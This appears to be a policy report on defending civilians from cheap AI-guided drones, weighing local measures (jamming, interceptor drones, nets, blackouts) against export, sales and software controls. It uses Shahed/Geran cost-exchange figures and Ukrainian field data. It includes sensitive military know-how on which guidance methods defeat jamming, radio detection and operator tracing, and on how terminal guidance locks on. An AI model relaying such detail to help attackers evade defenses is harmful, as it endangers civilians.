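# Protecting Civilians from Cheap AI-Guided Drones: Local Defenses Compared with Central Controls

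## Background: cheap drones and the two ways of protecting people from them

A drone is an aircraft without a pilot on board. Cheap ones cost from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands, and since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used them in large numbers, both at the front and against cities and power plants hundreds of kilometers behind it. During fighting in 2026, Iran launched thousands of drones at targets along the Persian Gulf coast, according to *Shahed-131 and 136* (2026), a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Police in countries at peace worry about smaller drones over stadiums and airports. Some drones follow a route set before launch, some are flown by a person watching a video feed, and a growing number carry software that can recognize a target and steer toward it.

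Officials can defend people and sites locally, with jammers, guns, nets and walls, or restrict the parts, aircraft and software that attackers need. Most programs do some of both.

### The main types of drone

Hobby quadcopters are the four-rotor camera drones that shops sell to photographers. They can hover, and almost anyone can learn to fly one in an afternoon. Attackers use them to watch a target or drop something about as heavy as a grenade.

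An FPV ("first-person view") drone is smaller and quicker. Its pilot wears goggles showing live video from a camera on its nose and usually flies the drone, with its explosive charge, straight into the target. It costs less than many camera drones, so armies can afford to lose one on every flight. Its weakness is its short range, since someone has to launch it within perhaps 20 kilometers of its target.

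A one-way attack drone is a pilotless aircraft that carries explosives and destroys itself when it hits its target. The best-known model is the Iranian Shahed-136, a delta-winged aircraft about 3.5 meters long with a rear propeller. Russia received its first Shaheds in August 2022 and by the end of that year had made a $1.75 billion deal to build them at home under the name Geran-2. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* (2026) describes how Russian engineers then repeatedly changed the engine, navigation, radio and warhead, often using commercial electronics from China. By early 2026, Gerans carried radios that relayed signals between drones, so an operator in Russia could watch through the camera of a drone deep inside Ukraine and redirect it.

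Outsiders disagree about what a Shahed costs. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, gives about $193,000 each for a large order from Iran and about $70,000 for one built in Russia, the latter a figure CNN got from Ukrainian military intelligence. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* (2025) uses $35,000, halfway between the lowest estimate and the often-quoted $50,000, and treats even that as on the high side. Ukrainian analysts cited by UNITED24 Media consider $50,000 to $70,000 more realistic. Officials would do better to use a range of $35,000 to $70,000 than a single number, since the difference can determine whether a given defense pays for itself.

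The jet-powered successor is faster but more expensive. Russia first put a jet engine into the old Geran airframe, which was too weak for the strain, and in 2026 introduced two redesigned models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Nearly all the public figures on them come from Ukrainian military intelligence, which can examine wreckage but also wants foreign governments to take the threat seriously. Janes, a defense publisher, relayed the agency's data on the Geran-4. For the Geran-5, Kyiv Post's *Russia's Jet-Powered Geran-5 Drone Can Fly 600 km/h, Carry 90 kg Warhead* reports the original speed, and UNITED24 Media reports the range. NV's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency described an upgraded version that reaches 1,000 km/h.

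| Type | Rough price | Range | Speed | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby quadcopter | A few hundred to a few thousand dollars | Up to about 10 km | 50–70 km/h | Under 1 kg |
| FPV drone | About $300–1,000 | About 5–20 km | 100–150 km/h | About 1–3 kg |
| Propeller-driven one-way attack drone (Shahed-136, Geran-2) | $20,000–80,000, depending on the estimate | 1,000–2,500 km | About 180 km/h | 20–50 kg; up to about 100 kg in some Russian versions |
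| Jet-powered Geran-4 | Higher than the Geran-2 | Up to 450 km | Up to 500 km/h | 50 or 90 kg |
| Jet-powered Geran-5 | Higher than the Geran-2 | Up to 1,000 km | 600 km/h; up to 1,000 km/h after the upgrade | About 90 kg |

A drone's speed matters to the defender mainly because it cuts the time to respond. If radar detects a drone 30 kilometers away, the crew has ten minutes at 180 km/h, a little over three and a half at 500 km/h, and less than two at 1,000 km/h. But Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) points out that the jets lack the low price that was the earlier Gerans' main advantage, and the Geran-4 flies less than half as far as a Geran-2. Even so, jets made up about 15 percent of Russia's long-range attack drones in June 2026, according to Janes, and Ukraine's top general at the time said Russia was aiming for half. Euromaidan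 Press' *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* gives an estimate of current output from HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency.

### From parts to impact

Every drone attack follows the same steps. Someone makes the parts, a factory or workshop assembles them, a buyer takes delivery of the drone, a crew launches it, and it flies until it hits something.

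Export controls act on the first link by forbidding a country's companies to sell engines, chips or radios to certain customers. Registration and sales rules act on the buyer. Remote ID, a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position in flight, partly acts on the buyer too, because it lets police connect a drone with its owner. Software limits are set before launch. A manufacturer can program a drone not to enter closed airspace, or a government can restrict autonomy software, the code and trained models that let a drone navigate, recognize a target or attack without an operator. Interception happens during the minutes of flight. Hardening comes last and consists of physical changes, such as nets, walls or spare equipment, that reduce the damage from a drone that gets through.

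Not every measure works on every drone. The Russian military buys the Geran, so registration laws won't stop it. Sales rules can cover hobby quadcopters bought in shops, but not drones that attackers build at home. In *The ungoverned sky*, a study of domestic extremists for the Lowy Institute in Australia, Paterson and Khalil (2026) single out 3D printing as a threat that needs its own policy.

The launch link is also hard to police because drones can be launched from many places. CSIS lists trucks, railway cars and ships among the vehicles that can launch a Shahed, and a short-range drone can start from a street near its target. Vandenberg Coalition's *Drone Primer* (2026) looks at two operations in which special forces used drones behind enemy lines, and concludes that the drones let a few people do far more damage than they otherwise could have. Distance from a hostile border therefore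 protects people less than the ranges in the table suggest.

The chance to stop a drone early in the supply chain also passes quickly. On October 15, 2025, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran drone whose satellite receiver Russian workers had installed on October 8. An export control can stop a receiver from reaching the factory, but once the receiver is there, defenders may have a week before the drone attacks.

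A small formula shows how the measures combine. If an attacker launches *N* drones, defenders stop a share *p* of them (the interception rate), and each drone that arrives does damage *d*, then

total damage = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Controls lower *N*, interception raises *p*, and hardening lowers *d*. If attackers launch 100 drones and defenders stop 80 percent, 20 arrive. Cutting the launches to 75 would reduce the damage by a quarter. So would raising the interception rate to 85 percent, or hardening targets enough to reduce the damage per hit by a quarter. The three terms aren't fully independent, since a smaller wave is easier to stop. Attackers also adapt to defenses, as Russia did when it switched to jet drones because Ukraine had become good at stopping propeller drones.

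### Distributed defense and central control

In this report, distributed defense means protection at or near the people and sites at risk, run by many separate bodies. Examples include a hospital that puts a net over its generators and a Ukrainian crew that flies interceptor drones, which are cheap and fast and destroy other drones in the air. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, describes a $2,100 interceptor from a volunteer nonprofit.

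Central control is a government restriction on who may make, buy, export or use drones, their parts or their software. Government-owned equipment that doesn't restrict anyone, such as an air force's national radar network, counts as a defense, even if it is centrally managed.

In practice, local defenses and central controls depend on each other. Local police may need a federal certificate before they can jam or shoot down a drone. Interceptor crews find their targets with radar that many units share and that no town could afford alone. Central controls depend on customs officers and shopkeepers to apply them case by case.

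### The case for decentralized defense

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, made the general argument for preferring defenses that many people control. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed judging technologies by whether they make attack or defense easier, and speeding up those that favor defense. He called this d/acc, for defensive (or decentralized, or differential) acceleration. His reasoning is political as much as military. He argues that people who can easily defend themselves don't need a strong protector and can keep their freedom, as the Swiss did behind their mountains, but that when attack is easy, people end up at war or under whoever offers to guard them.

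Buterin wrote little about physical attack, which matters to anyone applying this idea to drones. In a short section of the 2023 post on large-scale physical defense, he argues mainly that resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile shields. His examples are satellite internet, which kept Ukraine connected, and tools that let people live without long supply chains. He was uneasy about enthusiasm for military technology because it assumes that the leading power will stay on the right side. He also granted that defensive technology doesn't suit every field, since nobody wants a world in which everyone must wear body armor. His closest example to an AI-guided attack was a dictator who sends a robotic invasion fleet across a border before midnight. He used it to show what happens when no human soldier can refuse an order, and did not suggest how to stop the fleet.

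Buterin's follow-up post, *d/acc* (January 2025), keeps physical defense as one of four fields, alongside biology, computer security and information. But he lists only hacking, an engineered plague and persuasion as ways an AI could take over the world, leaving out physical force. Neither post sets out a defense against drones.

The second post also supports some central control. Buterin took most seriously the criticism that AI was coming too fast for defenses alone, so governments must also "slow down the bad." He proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He disliked export controls on AI hardware because they rely on trusting one's own side and not the other, and he wanted limits that bind everyone equally. He also expected governments to exempt their own militaries from any AI safety rule,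 a concern that applies well to drones because armies are their largest users.

Buterin's posts support nets, backup power and spare transformers fairly directly, but interceptor drones only by extension. *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword* (2026), an essay in the Ukrainian newspaper ZN.UA, makes that extension but objects that the recognition software that steers an interceptor onto a Shahed also steers a strike drone onto a column of vehicles. The essay concludes that law should govern how people use the technology. If the essay is right about the software, speeding up "defensive" drone software speeds up attack as well, and banning it would disarm some of the defenders.

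### The case for central control

The argument for central controls is that they can reduce the threat to every site at once. An attacker can pick any substation, school or railway yard, so local defenders have to protect them all, and a net over one does nothing for the next. A control that keeps a thousand drones from being built makes all of these places safer, including sites that nobody thought to defend and towns that couldn't have afforded defenses. For Russia's long-range drones, Chinese parts are an obvious target for controls. Meduza's *Russia's new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026) reports experts' view that the program is "critically dependent" on Chinese components, and both new jet models use engines from one Chinese maker, Telefly. But a control has to hold at every supplier and every border, because a buyer can get parts through any one that fails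 to enforce it. Restricting these parts would also require China's cooperation, which no mayor or interior minister can order.

### The order of decisions

An official with a limited budget has to begin by asking which of these drones could plausibly reach the people in question, and how much AI guidance changes the answer. The next steps are to compare the price of stopping one drone with the price of sending it, and to examine the record of interception in Ukraine and the Gulf. Because some drones get through, the official must then consider hardening. In a city at peace, the official must also settle who may lawfully act against a drone, and how to do so without endangering the people below. It makes sense to ask how central controls could reduce the local burden only after these steps, looking first at exports of components, then at registration and sales, and finally at autonomy software.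 The official divides the money last, because that decision depends on all the other answers.

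## Deciding which drones to defend against: what AI guidance changes

A jammer can protect a power station from a drone flown by radio, but not from one that doesn't need a radio link. Before buying equipment, an official therefore has to ask how the drones that could plausibly attack are steered. AI guidance weakens defenses that rely on signals, which are often the cheapest, but not those that detect or stop the aircraft itself.

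### Levels of guidance

A person flies the simplest drones by radio, receiving video from the camera and sending back steering commands. Defenders can pick up these signals with a receiver to get warning of an attack, or block them with noise from a jammer, and police can trace them to the person with the controller. Armies have avoided these defenses without AI by using a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and commands. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes how Russia and Ukraine both turned to cables while camera guidance was still unreliable.

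A drone can fly a preset route without a pilot, using GPS or a similar satellite system to steer to the coordinates the launch crew entered. It needs no control link that defenders could detect or jam, and the crew can be far away by the time the drone arrives. Defenders can still jam the satellite signals, or send false ones that make the drone miscalculate its position and drift off course.

With terminal guidance, a human operator still picks the target, flies the drone close to it and marks it on the screen, and then onboard software steers the last part of the flight. Once the software has locked on, jamming is too late to stop the drone.

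A drone can find its position without satellites by photographing the ground and comparing the pictures with stored images. Russia has begun to fit Geran-5 drones with an optical navigation module called Susanin, which uses high-contrast points on the ground by day and streetlights and stretches of road by night, according to 24 Канал's *Україна може повернутися до світломаскування* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Russian engineers are also trying other substitutes for satellite navigation. Laichter's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes a device from a downed Geran that measures the Earth's magnetic field.

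At the highest level of autonomy, software also selects the target. Someone launches the drone toward an area, and it attacks whatever its software classifies as a target, without anyone approving the strike.

Many drones combine several of these levels. A long-range drone might navigate by satellite for most of its route, switch to images of the ground where defenders jam satellite signals, and use terminal guidance at the end. The table treats each level separately and assumes that a drone without an operator sends no radio signals.

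| What steers the drone | Radio detection | Jamming the control link | Jamming or faking satellite signals | Finding the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, by radio | Works | Works | Limited effect | Works |
| Operator, by fiber-optic cable | Fails | Fails | Limited effect | Possible, but without a signal to trace |
| Preset satellite route | Fails | Fails | Works, unless the receiver can resist it | Fails |
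| Terminal guidance, after an approach by radio | Works at least until lock-on | Works only before lock-on | Limited effect | Works while the operator transmits |
| Matching the ground to stored images | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Software that selects its own target | Fails | Fails | Depends on how the drone navigates | Fails |

The assumption that these drones are radio-silent doesn't always hold. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes relay radios on Russia's long-range drones. A receiver can detect these radios, but a jammer has to break several links instead of one.

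Radar, microphones, cameras, guns, interceptor drones and nets can work at every level because they act on the aircraft, not on its signals. They are limited by the aircraft's size, noise, weight and speed. For instance, *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that ISW thinks jets may get past some of Ukraine's sound sensors by flying the last part of the route silently, which has nothing to do with guidance software. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the interception rate at 95 to 100 percent for ordinary Shaheds and at least 80 percent for jets. These are a commander's figures about his own forces, but they suggest that drones have become harder to shoot down mainly because of speed, not better guidance.

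### How a camera holds a target

When the operator marks a target, the drone's computer stores a description of that part of the image. In each new video frame, software finds the area that resembles it most. If the match has moved left, the autopilot turns the drone left, repeating this correction many times a second until impact. All of this happens on board, so the drone keeps steering toward the target even if it loses the radio link.

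The weak point of AI guidance is matching the camera image to the target. A simple tracker compares pixels and can lose a vehicle in shadow or under trees. Newer trackers use a neural network, software that has learned from many example pictures, to recognize the kind of object and follow it for longer, but they still make mistakes. ISW describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armored vehicle, then veered off at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

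Whether a jammer can protect a site depends on how far from the target the drone's software takes over. The best-known Ukrainian module does so for the last 400 to 500 meters, which an FPV drone at 120 km/h covers in about 15 seconds. A jammer that reaches 300 meters would cut the pilot's link only after the drone had stopped needing it. If the software can lock on from farther away, the jammer needs more range. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, puts target recognition at an average of 1 kilometer in combat and up to 2 in ideal conditions. Extending a jammer's reach from 500 meters to 2 kilometers multiplies the area it covers by 16, and in a town it could also disrupt the many other radios in that area.

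### Field evidence on terminal guidance

The module is the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Velhan (2025), in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, cites a report in the French newspaper *Le Monde* that it costs $50 to $100 and that about 20 brigades use it. In one unit's trials, the first ten launches all hit, including some at targets where terrain blocked the radio signal. A pilot in another brigade, Nemesis, described a lower success rate in combat, with roughly half of the brigade's first 20 strikes succeeding.

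*Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, DroneXL's summary of a Kyiv Independent investigation, reports a larger improvement. Preliminary data from one brigade showed the hit rate rising from 20 to 80 percent. CSIS reports a similar rise, from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but attributes it to autonomous navigation in general. It also notes that Ukrainian forces expect such drones to hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

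The company's claims are a little lower. In *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*, Litnarovych reports that its chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told UNITED24 Media that the module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds 10 percent to the cost. The article gives a price of $448 for a complete drone with the module. If the module alone costs $50 to $100, it adds somewhat more than 10 percent, and DroneXL's range of 10 to 20 percent fits better. Either way, the extra cost is too small to deter an attacker who can get the module.

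These figures all come from the maker, from units that chose to buy the product, or from interviews with people on the Ukrainian side, so none is an independent count. CSIS and the single brigade may agree because their figures reflect the same few units. The samples are also tiny. Ten hits out of ten are compatible with a true hit rate of about 70 to 100 percent, and ten out of 20 with a rate of about 27 to 73 percent.

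For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that terminal guidance raises the hit rate from one drone in five to about one in two, or four in five in a bad case. If an attacker sends 100 FPV drones at a place that relies mainly on jamming, 50 to 80 would hit instead of 20. Guidance adds fewer hits where the main defenses are guns, nets or interceptors, because it doesn't help drones get past them.

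The evidence for larger drones is about how many are used. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, Janes, 2026) reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. The Hornet is a one-way attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometers, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. Rozouvan's source, a single unnamed defense official or insider, said most of the strikes used AI guidance. The figure counts drones used and does not show how many hit their targets.

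Rozouvan also cites a Russian security source, quoted by the state news agency Tass, as confirmation that Ukraine uses autonomously guided drones. But that source said most of them fly pre-programmed routes, which satellite-guided drones have done for years. Many news reports use "autonomous" for both AI guidance and pre-programmed flight, so an official who reads the word in a threat briefing should ask which one it means.

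### From June 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025, ISW found that neither army was using AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer said camera guidance was still "raw" and that FPV cameras couldn't recognize targets 500 meters away. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

That finding is now out of date for terminal guidance. Mass production of FPV drones with the TFL-1 began in September 2025, and by October DroneXL described the technique as fairly standard across Ukraine's FPV fleet. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) dates the next step to spring 2026, when mid-range drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly. The Hornet figures came that September. Axe is enthusiastic about these drones, and Janes relied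 on one source, but they agree on the timing.

Part of the disagreement with ISW is over what counts as fully AI-enabled. ISW excluded drones that needed a person to pick out the target, so the TFL-1 would not qualify even today. DroneXL's founder made a similar distinction in July 2026. According to DroneXL (2026), "Level 1 means a human picks every single target," and the difference between that and a drone that searches and attacks by itself is much more than an engineering detail.

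Evidence of drones that choose their own targets is older but weaker than the headlines suggest. ISW's 2025 paper included reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 small drones a day that selected targets without an operator authorizing the strike. They flew in test groups of two to six and carried Nvidia computers to process the video. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow 2026), an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, describes a drone that chose targets by itself, with no connection to its operator, and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026.

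Drones with an autonomous guidance system struck Kyiv on December 2, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in the specialist newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike a target without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100. Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using daytime attacks on Ukrainian cities both to calibrate its camera guidance and to frighten people. Luzghin points to 60 to 65 jet drones sent at Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, a pattern that fits either purpose.

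Ukrainian developers were much more doubtful that full autonomy would arrive soon. In the article DroneXL summarized in 2025, Azhnyuk said that one-off demonstrations were feasible but mass deployment was "nowhere in sight," and CSIS researcher Kate Bondar said that software could tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian. The Ukrainian news agency УНН still judged in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) that AI could not fully replace the operator. How much the software's reliability matters depends on the attacker. Ukraine has humans choose the targets for deep strikes because the drones spend so long over civilian areas. An attacker who doesn't mind hitting the wrong building can use software that Ukraine would reject, so officials shouldn't take comfort in its mistakes.

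It is also hard to tell after a strike what the software did. On December 3 a jet drone hit the roof of a shopping center in Kyiv and killed at least four people. An operator could have aimed it there, jamming could have thrown it off course, or software could have selected the roof, and the damage would look much the same. To distinguish these causes, investigators need the drone's computer or a record of its radio traffic. Until they publish such evidence for more strikes, any estimate of the share of drones that select their own targets will be a guess.

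### What this does to jamming over a city

Jamming used to be a fairly safe way to protect a city, because a Shahed that lost its satellite signal might fly past its target and come down in a field. Jamming is less safe against a drone that has a camera and instructions for what to do when it loses its way. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, told the Financial Times that such a drone normally keeps searching for a target while it has fuel, but that under another program it strikes anywhere (relayed in Skuratov, 2026, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*). He also says that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*).

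This is one well-informed official's account, not a measurement, but it bears on where to put a jammer. A jammer in the middle of a city may protect a ministry while endangering the apartment block next door. One on the city's approaches is more likely to confuse a drone over open country, while there is still time to shoot it down. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes an antenna in the woods near the Belarusian border that helps to stop drones before they reach Kyiv. A town would struggle to arrange this alone, because the best site for its jammer may be in another district.

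Ground-matching navigation has revived the old precaution of blackouts, because drones that find their way by streetlights lose some of their landmarks when the lights are off. A presidential adviser said in Mukhina (2026), *Russian "Susanin" drone component may push Ukraine into nighttime blackouts*, that roads and highways would go dark first, and by mid-November the Kyiv region was again recommending blackouts. In 24 Канал's *Російські дрони полюють за новою системою* (2026), the military expert Ivan Kyrychevskyi says it is not yet clear how much this helps, and the article warns that darkness could make work harder for the Ukrainian aircrews who hunt drones. Blackouts also do nothing by day. They cost little in equipment, but dark roads cause accidents, so a region would do well to try blackouts on a few routes before ordering them everywhere.

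### Three attackers to plan for

How much of this applies to a site depends on who might attack it. A state that builds one-way attack drones by the thousand, such as Russia or Iran, can use any level of guidance. A militia that a government arms, as Iran has armed the Houthis in Yemen, belongs in the same category because it has a state's designs. Anyone within reach of either should plan as if jamming will fail, even though it may stop some drones.

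An organized group that buys parts, such as a militia, terrorist organization or drug cartel, has money and a few technicians but no factory for engines or chips. It therefore assembles or modifies drones by the dozen from what it can buy.

A lone attacker using shop-bought drones usually has one or two of them and little practice, and has to stand within a few kilometers of the target.

Groups have carried out the deadlier attacks. In October 2016, an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq when it exploded as they were examining it. The group's crews later dropped grenades from radio-controlled quadcopters during the battle for Mosul. In January 2018, 13 home-built drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia's Defense Ministry said the drones were navigating by satellite to preset coordinates, and that its forces shot down seven and brought down the other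 six electronically. That August, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a parade in Caracas where President Nicolás Maduro was speaking. On October 7, 2023, Hamas dropped explosives from commercial drones on Israeli observation posts at the start of its assault.

Individuals who tried to use drones for attacks have mostly failed or chosen symbolic targets. In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a Massachusetts man who planned to fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol on satellite-guided model aircraft. In 2015 a Japanese protester landed a drone carrying slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the prime minister's office, where it sat unnoticed for about two weeks. In 2020 a modified quadcopter crashed beside an electrical substation in Pennsylvania. US agencies concluded that its operator, whom they hadn't identified, probably meant to disrupt the power supply. In November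 2024 the FBI arrested a Tennessee man on charges of planning to fly a drone with explosives into a substation in Nashville.

Two of these nine cases, the attack on the Russian bases and the Ferdaus plot, involved automatic guidance, and in both it was a preset satellite route. Investigators have published no evidence of terminal guidance or target-selecting software in any of the nine. But these are well-known cases, not a full count, and they all date from before September 2025, when FPV drones with the TFL-1 went into mass production, so they are weak evidence about what a group could do now.

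A group is more likely than a lone attacker to take up terminal guidance next. The hardware is cheap and much of the vision software is free, but someone still has to make them work reliably on a particular drone, which one Ukrainian engineer told *Le Monde* is extremely difficult. Once the system works, less skilled people can use it. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas flying by hand took many hours of practice.

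Radio detection and a police team that can reach the operator quickly are still the sensible first defenses for a stadium or town hall where the main threat is one person with a shop-bought drone. A substation or port that an organized group might attack also needs radar or cameras to detect drones that send no signals, and these should come before a jammer.

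## Calculating the cost exchange

Once officials know which drones could reach a site, they next need to work out whether the site can afford to stop them. News reports usually give only the price of a missile divided by the price of the drone it shot down. Officials need two other measures too, because a defense can look ruinously expensive on one measure and cheap on another.

| Measure | Formula | Question it helps to answer |
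|---|---|---|
| Cost-exchange ratio | Defender's cost to stop one drone ÷ attacker's cost for that drone | Can the defender keep this up as long as the attacker can? |
| Attacker's cost per target hit | Price of one drone ÷ share of drones that get through | How cheaply can the attacker keep hitting things? |
| Defender's cost against the loss prevented | Cost of the defense ÷ (hits prevented × damage per hit) | Is the defense worth having? (Below 1, it is.) |

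### The cost-exchange ratio

Patriot is an American air defense system whose interceptor missiles cost over $3 million each. Against a Shahed that cost $35,000 to build, the ratio is

$3,000,000 ÷ $35,000 ≈ 86,

so the defender spends $86 for every dollar the attacker spent. If the Shahed cost $70,000, the ratio is 43. FPRI's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), from an American foreign policy institute, uses $4 million for the newest Patriot missile, the PAC-3 MSE, and gets 114. The defender loses badly on any of these figures.

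The number of missiles fired per drone affects the cost ratio more than the exact prices do. Crews often fire two at one target, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ukrainian News' *Air defense stockpiles on verge*, and that doubles the ratio. FPRI reports that Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf were shocked to see batteries fire eight at a single Iranian drone. At $4 million each, eight missiles cost $32 million, more than 900 times the price of the drone.

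Interceptor drones can bring the ratio below 1. C4ISRNET (2026), a defense news site, gives a price of $3,000 to $5,000 and an average success rate above 60 percent. At 60 percent, a crew needs about 1.7 interceptors for each drone it destroys, so

cost per kill = price ÷ success rate = $5,000 to about $8,300.

That is 14 to 24 cents for each dollar Russia spent on a $35,000 Shahed.

The 60 percent figure is uncertain because the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine calls it a "mission success rate," which could mean several things. In February 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief reported about 6,300 interceptor flights and more than 1,500 Russian drones destroyed, or roughly one kill for every four flights, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*. If every flight used up an interceptor, each kill cost $12,600 to $21,000. If crews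 landed and reused the interceptors that found nothing, it cost less. Either way, the defender spends less than the attacker, so the uncertainty about the 60 percent doesn't change the conclusion for Shaheds.

The cost exchange does change for cheaper targets. A defender who spends $5,000 to shoot down a $500 FPV drone spends ten times as much as the attacker, even with one of the cheapest interceptors available. Decoys cause the same problem. C4ISRNET reports that foam-and-plywood decoys make up roughly a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks, and a crew that can't tell a decoy from a Shahed has to use an interceptor on it.

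A few expensive shots can also raise the average cost sharply. If defenders stop most Shaheds for $8,300 each and the rest with one Patriot missile each, their average cost passes $35,000 once they use Patriots on more than about one drone in 110. This may be why accounts of Ukraine's position differ. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* says Ukraine has kept a favorable ratio overall, while C4ISRNET says the exchange is unfavorable whenever Ukraine fires a Patriot at a drone. Both can be right if Ukraine rarely uses Patriots this way.

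Jet-powered Gerans cost both sides more than the propeller models. Meduza cites estimates that they are several times as expensive to build, and Ukraine needs faster interceptors to catch them.

### What each hit costs the attacker

CSIS could not compare Russian and Ukrainian spending in its study of Russia's drone strikes because the data did not show which weapon had stopped which drone. Some crews use machine guns or fake satellite signals, which cost little, and others use missiles. CSIS instead calculated what Russia paid for each target it hit.

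They worked from the Ukrainian air force's social media reports, which Petro Ivaniuk had compiled into a dataset. The reports covered September 28, 2022, to December 28, 2024, and more than 14,700 one-way attack drones. About 90 percent of the Shaheds failed to reach their targets. With *P* for the price of a drone and *p* for the interception rate,

cost per target hit = *P* ÷ (1 − *p*) = $35,000 ÷ 0.10 = $350,000.

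If defenders stop 95 percent of the drones, half as many get through and each hit costs Russia twice as much. If they stop only 80 percent, each hit costs half as much. The table shows how the cost per hit also varies with the price of a Shahed, using the lowest and highest estimates CSIS found.

| Interception rate | Shahed at $20,000 | Shahed at $35,000 | Shahed at $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $100,000 | $175,000 | $400,000 |
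| 90% | $200,000 | $350,000 | $800,000 |
| 95% | $400,000 | $700,000 | $1,600,000 |

The two estimates of a Shahed's price, $20,000 and $80,000, differ fourfold, which affects the cost exchange as much as the difference between a mediocre defense and a very good one. The higher estimate came from a British analyst who inspected the parts of a captured Shahed in October 2022, and the lower one from an Israeli missile expert writing in January 2023. Both made their estimates before Russia had scaled up its own production.

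CSIS put the cost of Russia's most cost-effective missile, probably the Kh-22, at around $1 million per target hit. If a Shahed costs $35,000, defenders would have to stop 96.5 percent of them to raise the cost per hit to the same level. But a Kh-22 carries about 1,000 kilograms of explosive and a Shahed about 50. Per kilogram delivered, the Shahed costs about seven times as much. The Shahed is a cheap way to hit a transformer or an apartment, but its small warhead makes it poorly suited to destroying a bridge.

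CSIS's data also counted decoys as Shaheds, which makes the defense look better than it was. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) separated the two for a later period, using official Ukrainian estimates. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones, and recorded 886 hits. The hits equal 17 percent of all the drones but 29 percent of the strike drones.

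By the same figures, each hit that month cost Russia between about $121,000, if decoys were free, and about $203,000, if a decoy cost as much as a Shahed. Even the higher figure is well below the $350,000 in the earlier study. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* puts Shahed hit rates in autumn 2025 at 15 to 20 percent, which gives a cost per hit of $175,000 to $233,000 without any correction for decoys.

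For jet-powered drones, the cost of each hit depends heavily on how quickly defenders adapt. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that Ukraine raised its interception rate against them from 50–60 percent in the summer to 77.4 percent. If a jet-powered drone costs three times as much as a $35,000 Shahed, Russia's cost per hit rose from $210,000–263,000 to about $465,000.

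National averages also hide large differences between places and nights. On December 11, 2025, 45 percent of the drones Russia launched hit something, compared with fewer than 5 percent in the mass attack of December 26–27. The first reason Anokhin gives for strikes becoming more effective is closeness to the front or the border, which shortens the drones' time in the air. A town near the border should therefore assume a lower interception rate than the national one.

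### The loss prevented

Neither calculation so far includes the value of what the drone would have destroyed. Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer, objected to leaving this out in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, written shortly after the US commander in the Middle East declared that American forces had "flipped the cost curve" against drones. Mitchell agreed that firing a PAC-3 at a $500 drone was unsustainable, but he worried that officials would apply the same cost comparison to defenses against far more dangerous weapons. He argued that they should compare an interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents.

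Mitchell's main example is Iran's launch of 200 ballistic missiles at Israel one night in October 2024. If a tenth of them had reached Israeli cities, 20 warheads of 750 kilograms each would have exploded in crowded places. No cheap weapon can stop such a missile. He adds that a $4 million interceptor isn't expensive compared with a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew, and that air defenses also keep enemy bombers away, a benefit that a count of destroyed drones leaves out.

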